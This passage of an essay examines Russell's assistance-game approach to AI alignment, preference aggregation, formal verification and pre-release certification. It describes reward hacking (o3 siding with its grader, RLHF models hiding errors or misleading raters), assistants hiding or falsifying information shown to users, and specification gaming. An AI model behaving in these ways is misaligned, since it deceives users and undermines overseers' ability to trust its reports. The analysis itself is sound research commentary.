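*Social Choice for AI Alignment* (2024), which Russell wrote with Vincent Conitzer and others, argues that when the people giving feedback disagree, developers should turn to social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine individual opinions into a decision. Developers already combine opinions, often without deliberately choosing a rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that ordinary RLHF with many raters is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting method that gives each option points based on its place in each voter's ranking.

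A known weakness of the Borda count is that adding a near-copy of a losing answer can make that answer win. If three raters prefer answer A to answer B and two prefer B, A wins. After a slightly worse copy of B is added, three raters rank the answers A, B, copy, and two rank them B, copy, A. With 2 points for first place, 1 for second and none for third, B now wins by 7 points to 6, although no rater has changed their mind about A and B. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the choice of voting rule can affect what they learn.

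### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's sum also fails when people hold different beliefs. Suppose Anna and Ben share a robot that can serve only one of them next year. Anna thinks there is an 80% chance of a dry summer, and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance. If they toss a coin, each has a 50% chance of getting the robot. If they agree that Anna gets it after a dry summer and Ben after a wet one, each expects an 80% chance of getting it. Both prefer this bet to the coin toss, so a machine that respects their unanimous preference should choose the bet.

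In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, Russell cites a result he proved with Critch and Desai, that the weights should then depend on whose predictions turn out to be correct. After some evidence arrives, each person's weight is proportional to

starting weight × the probability that person gave to the evidence.

If Anna and Ben start with equal weights and the summer is dry, her wishes then count four times as much as his. Someone with false beliefs about medicine could therefore lose influence over what the machine does about parks and music. Anna and Ben accepted the bet because each expected to win, but that is a weak reason to apply the rule to people who never agreed to it.

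Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have people negotiate the norms that each kind of AI system must follow. People who will never agree on a scale for comparing all outcomes may still agree on limits. For example, authors could have a veto over machines copying their work, even if most readers would enjoy the copies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that any developer has an incentive to build a machine that serves all of humanity impartially, or that such a machine could do the necessary calculations.

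Negotiated norms are more practical, but they tend to favour people with bargaining power. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond that the norms should be ones nobody could reasonably reject. Deciding whose objection is reasonable often means judging who has more at stake, which again requires comparing people's interests.

### Animals and people not yet born

Animals can't negotiate, and Russell's first principle mentions only human preferences. Animals still count indirectly, because people care what happens to them. But this makes a hen's suffering matter according to how many people mind it and how much, instead of how bad it is for the hen. Critics call this speciesist. It would protect pandas better than fish, because people care more about pandas.

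A machine could count animals' preferences directly and infer them from behaviour, as it does with people. Comparing utilities would then be much harder, and the answer would matter a great deal, since chickens alone outnumber people by about three to one.

Future people also count indirectly, through the concern that people alive today have for them. If a machine counts them directly, it must predict the preferences of people whose existence depends partly on what it does. Maximising total utility favours very large populations. Ten billion people with a utility of 10 each have a total of 100 billion, while 200 billion people with a utility of 1 each have a total of 200 billion. Maximising the average avoids this result but could favour a tiny, very happy population over a huge one that is almost as happy.

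The machine could also influence future people to want things that are easy to provide. Judging by the preferences of his first self gave ordinary Bob some protection against this, but people who don't yet exist have no earlier preferences for a machine to respect.

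## Can assistance games be made to work on realistic tasks?

The office-supplies game gives each player one move and can be solved with pencil and paper. Longer games are much harder, because the robot needs a plan that covers everything it might learn along the way. One such plan is "add bread now; if she then adds tomatoes, add more tomatoes; if she waits, add more bread". If each player has three possible actions, a three-turn plan must specify an action at 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 points, which gives 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, possible plans. For four turns there are about 10¹⁹.

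Planning is harder still because the human reacts to what she thinks the robot has understood, so her behaviour and the robot's best plan depend on each other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this problem by imagining a coordinator, but the coordinator has to choose among a huge number of rules for the human to follow.

### From two recipes to six

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) proved in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the coordinator can ignore nearly all of these rules without discarding the best strategy. The human knows her own preferences, so once a plan fixes how the robot will respond to each of her actions, a computer can work out her best action directly. If the human and the robot each have three actions and there are five possible preferences, the coordinator has only 3 options to consider per turn instead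 of 3⁵ × 3 = 729.

The test was a cooking task in which a simulated human and a robot add ingredients to a meal and only the human knows the recipe. The table shows how long a computer took to find the robot's best strategy when the task had two ingredients.

| Possible recipes | Standard method | With the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
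| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With a third ingredient, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds.

The shortcut also allows for people who make mistakes, as long as the chance of each action depends on how good it is. In simulations with four recipes, the human and robot cooked the right meal more than 90% of the time when the human taught the robot, even if she sometimes chose badly. When she acted as though she were cooking alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and 40% if she wasn't. But even six recipes is a very short list of things a person might want.

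### Building a house without seeing the plan

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, used a far larger task, in which a person and an assistant build a house together in Minecraft, a video game where players place and break blocks. Only the person can see the goal, a transparent outline of the finished house, and the two can't talk. The space has 1,100 positions, each either empty or filled with one of nine kinds of block. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier studies had used fewer than 20. Both players gain a point when an action brings the building closer to the goal and lose one when an action takes it further away.

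Laidlaw and colleagues' program, AssistanceZero, estimates how likely each kind of block is at each position, because no computer could store a separate probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. If it estimates that a position should hold oak with probability *p*, placing oak there earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, so the move raises the expected score only if *p* is above ½.

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, which mastered Go and chess by playing against itself and picks its moves by simulating how the game might continue. AlphaZero can do this because it is given the rules, which also determine who has won. An assistant isn't given the person's next action or the number of points an action will earn, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both. From everything that has happened so far, the network estimates which actions look promising, how many points are still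 to come, what the goal is and what the person will do next.

To choose an action, the program simulates many continuations. In each one it tries an action, draws a likely response from the person, and estimates the goal again in light of that response. It scores the step by averaging over the possible goals:

estimated reward = Σ P(θ | what has happened) × *R*(both actions; θ).

The estimate of the goal changes during the simulation, so the program can account for what it is likely to learn from the person's next move. After each batch of practice games, training brings the network's predictions closer to the real goals and actions, and its suggestions closer to the moves chosen by the search.

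Laidlaw and colleagues also tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that learns from the points alone. It had to learn to predict the goal and act on its predictions at the same time, and the points depended partly on the person's moves, over which it had little control. Early in training, the clearest signal was that its blocks were usually wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The table shows results with a simulated person, on houses that did not appear in training.

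| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best adjusted version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The adjusted version of PPO was rewarded only for blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from placing blocks that it could place itself.

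### Simulated people and real ones

An assistant that learns from so many practice games needs a simulated partner, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. The table shows how much of a house each of three simulated partners built alone, compared with real people.

| Builder | After 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | 96% | 100% |
| Imitates recordings of people | 17% | 71% |
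| Imitates people and also plans ahead | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | 42% | 95% |

The noisily rational builder worked much too fast and predicted people's next actions very poorly. The imitator, trained on 18 recordings of five people, predicted single actions well, but its small errors accumulated. Assistants that had practised with the two rational builders did worst when they were paired with other partners. So the most common assumption about human choice, that people are noisily rational, poorly described even people copying a blueprint, and this made the assistants less useful.

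Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained their final assistant, AssistanceZero, with the builder that both imitates and plans. They compared it with an assistant trained much as developers train language models before RLHF, first to predict builders' actions from 10,000 simulated games and then to imitate a human helper. Working with a simulated person, the comparison assistant built about 3% of the house and AssistanceZero built 26%.

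In a study that followed, sixteen people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitating program and with an expert human helper, in random order. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating program's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others.

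This is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful helper when nobody could list the possible goals. It is weaker evidence on whether the approach beats the methods companies use. The imitating program learned from only nine recordings of a human helper, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not test RLHF itself, partly because a rater can't easily judge whether moving left was more helpful than moving up. The goal was also unusually simple. It never changed, the person could see all of it, and a program could check it block by block.

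### Guarantees and their price

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find a strategy close to the best one. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, proved a guarantee for a simpler game that repeats over *T* rounds. In each round, the person acts on a preference, which may change between rounds. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, and responds. Both then see the payoff. They start with no shared convention about what her actions mean.

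Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give each player a learning algorithm. Over *T* rounds, the players together earn at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as *T*^(3/4). Ignoring constants and slow-growing factors, the shortfall averages 0.1 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100 million. If the players agree beforehand on a code for announcing new strategies, the shortfall grows only as √*T*, so it averages 0.01 per round after 10,000 rounds.

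The 63% comes from diminishing returns. The assistant's strategy is a list with one response for each thing the person might do, and she picks the entry that suits her best that day. The more good entries the list already has, the less another one adds. Efficient algorithms can reach 63% of the best result on problems of this kind. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more in their game unless RP and NP, two classes of problem that computer scientists generally believe to be different, are the same.

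The assumptions are demanding. The assistant can use various standard learning methods, but the person must also follow an algorithm, in which she works out a joint plan and changes it rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. Her sequence of preferences must be fixed before the game starts, which rules out an assistant that changes what she wants. The assistant also sees the payoff, whereas in the original game it receives no score that it could inflate. A real system would have to measure the payoff somehow, and could then learn to exploit the measurement. The running time also grows with the number of possible preferences, so the algorithms could not handle 10⁴⁰⁰ of them.

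Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found a class of games in which the robot learns the goal in one step. In their block-building example, a robot that expects the person to teach settles on a convention in which a block at the side means shape A and a block on top means shape B. It then identifies the right shape after one block, however unlikely that shape seemed at first. Working out the strategy takes only about as much computing as it would if the robot already knew the goal.

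This is possible when each goal has its own signal, the person loses nothing by signalling, and she chooses almost perfectly. If someone who wants B doesn't know the convention, she may put her block at the side, which would be harmless if she were building alone, but the robot will take it to mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge the concern that such robots depend more on their assumptions about people, but argue that the robots also respond better to what people do.

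The first condition also requires at least as many actions as goals. The Minecraft game has just over 20,000 actions, so even if each one carried a different message, a person would need more than 90 actions to single out one house among 10⁴⁰⁰. AssistanceZero gets round this by starting to help before it has worked out the whole plan. It can dig the foundations with very little information about the house, and leave the decorations until it has more.

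### Learning before acting, or while acting

RLHF separates learning a reward from optimising it, because developers build the scoring model from people's ratings before they train the assistant on it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that a machine that solves an assistance game can satisfy people's preferences better than one that learns a reward first and optimises it afterwards.

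Part of the advantage comes from choosing which questions are worth asking. Suppose a cooking assistant gives even odds to Anna preferring lemon or lime and is 95% sure that she isn't allergic to nuts. It would lose 1 point for using the wrong fruit and 100 for causing an allergic reaction. A system that tries to learn as much as it can from each question asks about the fruit, where it is least certain. But without asking, the average loss would be 0.5 points for the fruit and 5 for the nuts, so a system that aims to make a good meal asks about the nuts. If the recipe contains no nuts, it doesn't need to ask about them.

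RLHF gives a model little reason to ask questions. As Laidlaw and colleagues point out, it usually rewards single answers, and raters may find a question less helpful than a confident guess. A model can also gain by misleading raters, whereas the payoff in an assistance game doesn't depend on approval.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant installs software that works half the time, and can choose whether to switch on a log that reports failures. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without the log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing and gets 0. With the log, she runs it only when the software works and gets 0.5 on average, so the best assistant switches on the log. Under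 RLHF, by contrast, a model can have an incentive to hide error messages because raters prefer work that seems to have gone well.

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how developers might train a language model this way, but leave it to future work. The messages in a conversation would be the players' actions, and a large collection of written task descriptions would supply the goals. One language model would play a user with a task in mind. Another would read the task description and judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score from the judge. For programming tasks, hidden tests could replace the judge and reward the assistant for finding bugs that the user had missed.

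This would reward a model for asking questions and for looking beyond the user's approval. However, training could still exploit mistakes in the judge's scores, as when OpenAI's o3 learned to side with its grader. The problem hardly arises in Minecraft, where counting blocks leaves almost no room for error, but a judge of legal advice would be much easier to fool.

The methods that OpenAI and Anthropic have described using, RLHF and constitutional AI, are not assistance games. The online research list *Assistance games, assistive agents* also includes related research outside the framework, such as *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Ellis and colleagues, and work on helping people without inferring their rewards.

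### When a helpful assistant hides something

The assistant that switched on the log knew nothing that the user didn't, and Emmons and colleagues prove that such an assistant never needs to hide anything from a user who acts optimally. But when each side sees only part of the situation, even an assistant that fully shares the user's goals may do best to interfere with what she sees. Emmons and colleagues define interference as choosing an action that gives her less information than another action with otherwise the same effects.

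Suppose a user sees a list of four available versions of a program, only one of which works with her other software. The assistant knows which one, but it can only remove entries from the list. If she picks at random from the full list, she is right a quarter of the time, but if the assistant removes the other three versions, she is always right. She even learns more from the shorter list than from the full one, provided she knows how the assistant decides what to remove.

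If the assistant can tell the user which version works, it doesn't need to change the list. Emmons and colleagues prove that, in general, an assistant that can pass on everything it knows has no need to interfere. They still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people sometimes misunderstand them.

An assistant may also interfere with what a user sees in order to learn her preferences. For example, a user might be choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors and only a little about the brand of its ordinary processors. If both computers are of the ordinary kind, her choice reveals only which brand she prefers. The assistant can falsely make one look like a graphics machine, for her eventual benefit, because her choice then reveals the preference that matters for later jobs.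 This incentive disappears if the user and assistant can tell each other what they know.

People's mistakes can create an incentive too, even when neither side knows anything the other doesn't. In another example, a user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual says which is better and by how much, while a short summary says only which is better. Suppose she follows the noisy-choice formula with β = 1. With the manual, she gets

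½ × 1 × 0.731 + ½ × 7 × 0.999 = 3.86

on average, where 0.731 and 0.999 are her chances of choosing correctly in the two cases. With the summary, she treats the better setting as worth 4, chooses correctly 98.2% of the time and gets 3.93. The assistant therefore shows her the summary. This result depends on the formula, which makes her more careless when she knows that little is at stake.

Emmons and colleagues simulated a user choosing among five products, some of which an assistant could hide. The more information the assistant had that the user lacked, the more products it was best to hide. Hiding too many wasted the user's own knowledge. But if she chose almost at random, it was best to hide all but one, which amounts to making the choice for her.

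Emmons and colleagues conclude that not all interference is bad, and suggest that designers could have systems disclose their interference and let users override it. They avoid the word "deception" because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. Few users will know the policy that well, and someone who catches an assistant hiding information can't tell from that alone whether it is helping her or serving some other aim. For assistants that can talk, a general rule against hiding information may be worth the loss in value to the user, which is less than 2% in the example of the manual.

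## What would it take to prove that a machine is beneficial?

Russell describes his aim as "provably beneficial" AI. The phrase refers to a theorem: if a machine has a certain design, and the world and the people in it meet certain assumptions, people can expect to be at least as well off with the machine as without it. In symbols,

E[*U* | machine on] ≥ E[*U* | machine off],

where *U* measures how well things go by people's own preferences. The off-switch theorem is a small result of this kind, about a single decision. *Human Compatible* sketches a much more ambitious one, in which a machine with specified parts and learning methods would very probably do almost as much good as any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could.

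The inequality compares averages, so it permits a small chance of disaster. A machine with a 99.9% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 0.1% chance of doing 500 units of harm counts as beneficial, because it does about 0.5 units of net good on average. Somebody also has to choose the probabilities used in the average. In an assistance game, these probabilities are the machine's starting beliefs, which may be wrong.

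Russell warns that such a theorem is only as good as its assumptions. In cryptography, for example, a proof that an eavesdropper can't read a message may assume that she sees only the encrypted message, but attackers have broken real systems by measuring how long the computer takes to encrypt it. A theorem about a beneficial machine would need several assumptions that real systems have trouble meeting.

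| Assumption | What strains it |
|---|---|
| The machine pursues the objective in the theorem | Training taught OpenAI's o3 to side with its grader |
| Its starting beliefs allow for what people really want | Designers may leave out something, such as flowers |
| Its model of human behaviour is right | People make systematic mistakes as well as random ones |
| It finds the best action, or nearly the best | Exact planning is impractical for most realistic tasks |
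| The software does what its designers intended | One wrong sign can turn a loss into a gain |
| The machine doesn't change what people want | Recommendation programs can alter their users' tastes |
| One machine serves one person | Many machines will serve people who disagree |

Suppose each of these seven assumptions has a 95% chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all seven hold is then about 70%, so even a flawless proof has only about a 70% chance of guaranteeing a benefit. The machine might still do good if an assumption failed, but the proof would give no reason to expect it.

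### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote with Bengio, Omohundro and others, proposes a way to get guarantees about particular systems. A *world model* predicts what the AI's actions will do, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks the AI against both. The verifier produces either a proof that the AI meets the specification or an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. The AI can remain a black box if its outputs have to pass the verifier before they take effect.

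For example, the specification for a self-driving car might require it to stop before any pedestrian can reach its path. Nobody can predict exactly what a pedestrian will do, but the model can allow for every movement up to a certain speed, and the car must be safe in all of those cases. If a pedestrian stands 3 metres from the car's path and can move at 3 metres per second, the car has one second to stop. If its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second each second, it may drive at up to 18 km/h. Allowing for a sprinter who covers 6 metres per second makes the guarantee stronger but the car less useful, because the limit falls to 9 km/h.

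A specification like this is far smaller than a full account of human preferences. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a system to be able to satisfy it completely, so that optimising further gains nothing. They rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which covers everything people might want in every situation. Judgements by a pool of people are at level 1. Written principles that a black-box AI interprets are at level 2, roughly where RLHF and constitutional AI belong.

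The paper also suggests using assistance games. A verifier could check that a machine is provably beneficial to the human within the game, but the world model would need assumptions about how her behaviour relates to her preferences. The proof would therefore face the same difficulties that arise in learning preferences from behaviour.

Testing is not enough to prove that a machine is beneficial. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without trouble. A car that fails once every million miles on average would have a 37% chance of doing the same, so the test is weak evidence that the failure rate is any lower. It would take about three million trouble-free miles to be 95% sure that the rate is below one in a million, and the result would no longer apply if other drivers started to behave more aggressively around driverless cars. Testing can also miss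 faults that people find when they look for them on purpose. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got past its safeguards within a day of its release.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics mostly doubt the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules that a computer could reason with. Even with such rules, engineers would lack good enough data about starting conditions to prove strong claims about the real world.

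In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic says that some proposals need the equivalent of a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He says scientists don't know the function of about 40% of human RNA, and recently found some that assembles itself into rectangles in the gut. This is a strong objection to one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, an AI that would verify whether a new genetic sequence could be used to cause harm. The objection is much weaker against another example, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain known pathogens, because the machine could check each order against a list.

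Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies. The model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is no stronger than the model deserves. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a system that passes the verifier will meet its specification over *n* steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in 10,000 and there are 1,000 steps, that is about 90%. This answer is honest, but it means that guarantees will be weak where the science is weak.

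They also argue that an accurate enough model of the world must be possible, because an AI would need to predict the world reliably to carry out a complicated plan to take control. I think this is less convincing, because finding one way to cause harm is usually easier than ruling out every way.

Supporters of proof also reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is true, and it lets outsiders challenge them. But people who monitor a machine and correct it need to predict less in advance than people who want a proof before it starts.

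Other critics have looked for mathematical limits. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, considers the problem of having a system verify the meaning of its own outputs, and argues that even simplified versions are NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and a generally intelligent system as one that always matches or exceeds human ability. They prove that a system can't be both if people are to trust that it is safe.

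A simplified example shows how such a conflict can arise. If someone asks the system, "Will you answer no to this question?", both "yes" and "no" would be false, so a safe system must stay silent. A person who trusts the system can work this out and correctly answer "no", which the system can't do. This is a real limit on what one system can do, but failing at a few questions about itself wouldn't make a machine dangerous or much less useful.

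In a discussion of Dickson's essay, one of Tegmark's co-authors answered a similar objection, that no method can verify all software. He replied that engineers don't need such a method, because they can design systems that are easy to verify.

### What AI-written proofs change

The same co-author predicted that by 2026 AI would prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD, and that this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. One participant in the discussion was enthusiastic about software that carries its own proofs but still found the proposals "wildly unrealistic".

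The forecast about theorem proving has held up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes a start-up whose system proved a conjecture in quantum computing on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted this one. The system then improved the result twice.

This removes much of one obstacle, the large amount of specialised human work once needed to verify even simple properties of software. People don't have to trust or understand the AI that finds a proof, because a checker can verify the proof. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, the checker can consist of a few hundred lines of code that people wrote and can read.

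A proof checker only establishes that a conclusion follows from its premises. People usually know which statement they want to prove in mathematics, but with a powerful machine, much of the problem is writing the right statement. Suppose a specification for a cleaning robot says that no vase may break while the robot is in the room. A robot could meet it by always leaving before the vase hits the floor, and an AI could correctly prove that it does. Better provers also don't fill the gaps in our knowledge of biology or our data about people.

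The benefits should therefore come first where engineers can define both the system and its surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips with a time limit or a remote kill switch. A verified kill switch would be particularly useful to Russell's programme because it wouldn't depend on the machine having the right beliefs about people.

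### A machine that predicts but does not act

Yoshua Bengio wants to avoid giving the most capable machine any objective in the world. His nonprofit LawZero is developing his proposed "Scientist AI", which developers would train to understand the world and give truthful, probabilistic answers, without trying to please its users or bring about any outcome (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*).

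Such a system could also supervise AI agents. Suppose an agent proposes an action, and the predictor keeps several theories of how the world works. The chance of harm is

P(harm) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory).

Suppose the predictor assigns 99.99% probability to a theory under which the action is harmless, and 0.01% to one under which it has a one in ten chance of causing harm. The total probability of harm is then one in 100,000. A supervisor with a stricter limit would block the action, even though it is safe under the more probable theory. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss methods for approximating this kind of reasoning with neural networks.

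Russell's machine has to learn what people want because it acts for them, whereas Bengio's would make predictions and leave action to someone else. The coffee argument wouldn't apply to Bengio's machine, since it would have no plan that being switched off could disrupt. But a predictor that supervises agents still needs a definition of harm, so the problem of specification remains. Anyone can also turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would achieve a goal and carrying out the answer.

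Bengio told Goldman that he was "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. His confidence came from a line of thinking rather than a single breakthrough, and he expected the work to take "a reasonable number of years". Developers will need to show that training produces a disinterested predictor, since today's training sometimes produces aims nobody asked for. Bengio also accepts that people could misuse a safe method, and that companies prefer agents because they can make money from them quickly.

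### Certificates before release

Russell wants governments to make developers show that a powerful system is safe before they release it. According to AInauten's *Stuart Russell fordert KI-Lizenzen vor dem Chernobyl-Moment der Frontier-Modelle*, he called in June 2026 for licences and minimum standards that would apply even before developers build a system, as with nuclear power, aircraft and buildings. *Stuart Russell IASEAI AMA*, a summary of a question-and-answer session, reports that he prefers advance approval to fines after harm.

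Safety is fairly easy to define for an aircraft, which shouldn't touch the ground unintentionally. Russell acknowledged in January 2026 that it is much harder to define for AI, because a general system can do harm in countless ways. He therefore proposes "behavioural red lines", a list of things that no system may do, such as copying itself without permission, pretending to be a person or advising terrorists on biological weapons. Red lines leave out many harms, but a developer who can't show that a system will respect them has little basis for claiming to control it.

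The tolerable risk depends on the harm. In the question-and-answer session, Russell suggested that a system impersonating a human once a month might be acceptable. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he starts from a one-in-10-million chance of a meltdown at a nuclear plant and argues that the limit for extinction should be stricter, perhaps as low as one in a billion. By September 2026, InternetUA reported, he was asking for a limit of about one in 100 million a year. He contrasted this with the estimates of some company heads, who put the risk at one in ten or one in five.

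A yearly limit can't be compared directly with an overall chance of disaster. A 10% chance spread over ten years is about 1% a year, a million times Russell's limit of one in 100 million. Spread over a century, it is about 100,000 times the limit. Both figures are in line with his claim in December 2025 that AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

The limit is a judgement about how much worse extinction is than a meltdown. With 8 billion people alive, a one in 100 million chance of extinction each year amounts to 80 deaths a year on average, far fewer than people accept from road traffic. A stricter limit than for traffic makes sense if extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths because it also prevents all future lives. But that doesn't show why the limit should be one in 100 million.

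### A fixed delay or a fixed standard?

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Amodei was worried by the Hugging Face attack and by AI's growing role in building its successors. His plan would place independent evaluators inside companies, have companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk, whereas a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them.

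Amodei compared his proposal to the safety car in Formula 1, which slows the race without stopping it. Russell rejected the comparison, InternetUA reported. He said a new aircraft enters service only after it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. He compared the alternative to Boeing releasing a new aircraft every year and hoping to finish the tests in time.

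A slowdown lasts a set time, whatever risk remains at the end, while certification holds a system back until its risk is acceptable, however long that takes. A two-year slowdown would be too short if making a system safe takes ten years, and longer than necessary if it takes six months. Russell and Amodei are closer than their exchange suggests, though. Russell noted that Amodei also wants models to have safety certificates once they reach certain capabilities, and evaluators inside companies could gather the evidence for them.

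Russell also wants the government to decide. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra showed that a company's own tests can stop a release, but OpenAI chose the tests and the pass mark. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race that its CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow. Amodei has since partly agreed. In November he warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

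### Tests, delay and rivals

The most practical objection to certification is that there is no agreed test. Ordinary testing can't establish a risk as low as one in 100 million a year, since 95% confidence would require about 300 million years of operation without a disaster. Reactor engineers calculate such small risks from the failure rates of parts. If two independent safeguards each fail one time in 1,000, both will fail together one time in a million. But AI safeguards may not be independent, because a model that checks a copy of itself may miss the same mistakes. Until researchers have better methods, Russell's limit would in effect ban the systems it covers. He accepts this, and argues that people have the right to stop an unacceptably dangerous technology.

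Delay can do harm too. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, and if powerful AI could prevent 1% of these deaths, a year's delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. That is the expected number of deaths from a one-in-13,000 chance of everyone dying. Counting only people alive today, it would be worth waiting a year to remove a 10% risk, or even a 0.1% risk, but not to reduce a risk of one in a million to one in 100 million. The calculation supports Russell's demand for far safer systems more than it supports his exact limit, unless future generations also count. Delay would do less harm if, as Russell argues, many of the benefits don't require general AI. His example is the protein-folding models behind a 2024 Nobel Prize.

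Competition makes delay harder. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes the head of the chipmaker Nvidia as saying, "Run as fast as you can." According to InternetUA, President Trump called fears of extinction "fake" and said that legal limits would help China. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, reports that Russell thinks company heads want to "disarm" but would be removed by their investors if they did so alone. A national certificate would solve that problem within a country by binding every company there, but it would not bind foreign competitors. Bove also notes that China has taken a stricter approach to regulation than the United States, which weakens the claim that any rule would give China the lead. Proofs might also help between rival governments, since each can check a proof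 without trusting whoever wrote it. They would still need to know that the other side was running the system the proof described.

The risk estimates are also open to doubt. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. This is good evidence that the worry isn't a marketing trick, but the figures are opinions about something that has never happened. They can also change quickly. Dalrymple, for example, sharply cut the estimate that Transformer reported. Russell's case rests only on the principle that developers must show the risk is low, so it doesn't require any of these numbers to be right. An estimate that can change so much is a poor way to show that the risk is low.

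Current law requires less. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law requires a safety certificate before release. US federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November 2026, according to Stanton.

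Some proposals go further. A Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic's own draft bill would let the government block a model it found to pose an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over a billion dollars in damage (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*). A power to block dangerous models differs from a requirement to show that models are safe. If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, a government with only the power in Anthropic's draft would have to allow the model's release, while Russell's rule would keep it off the market.
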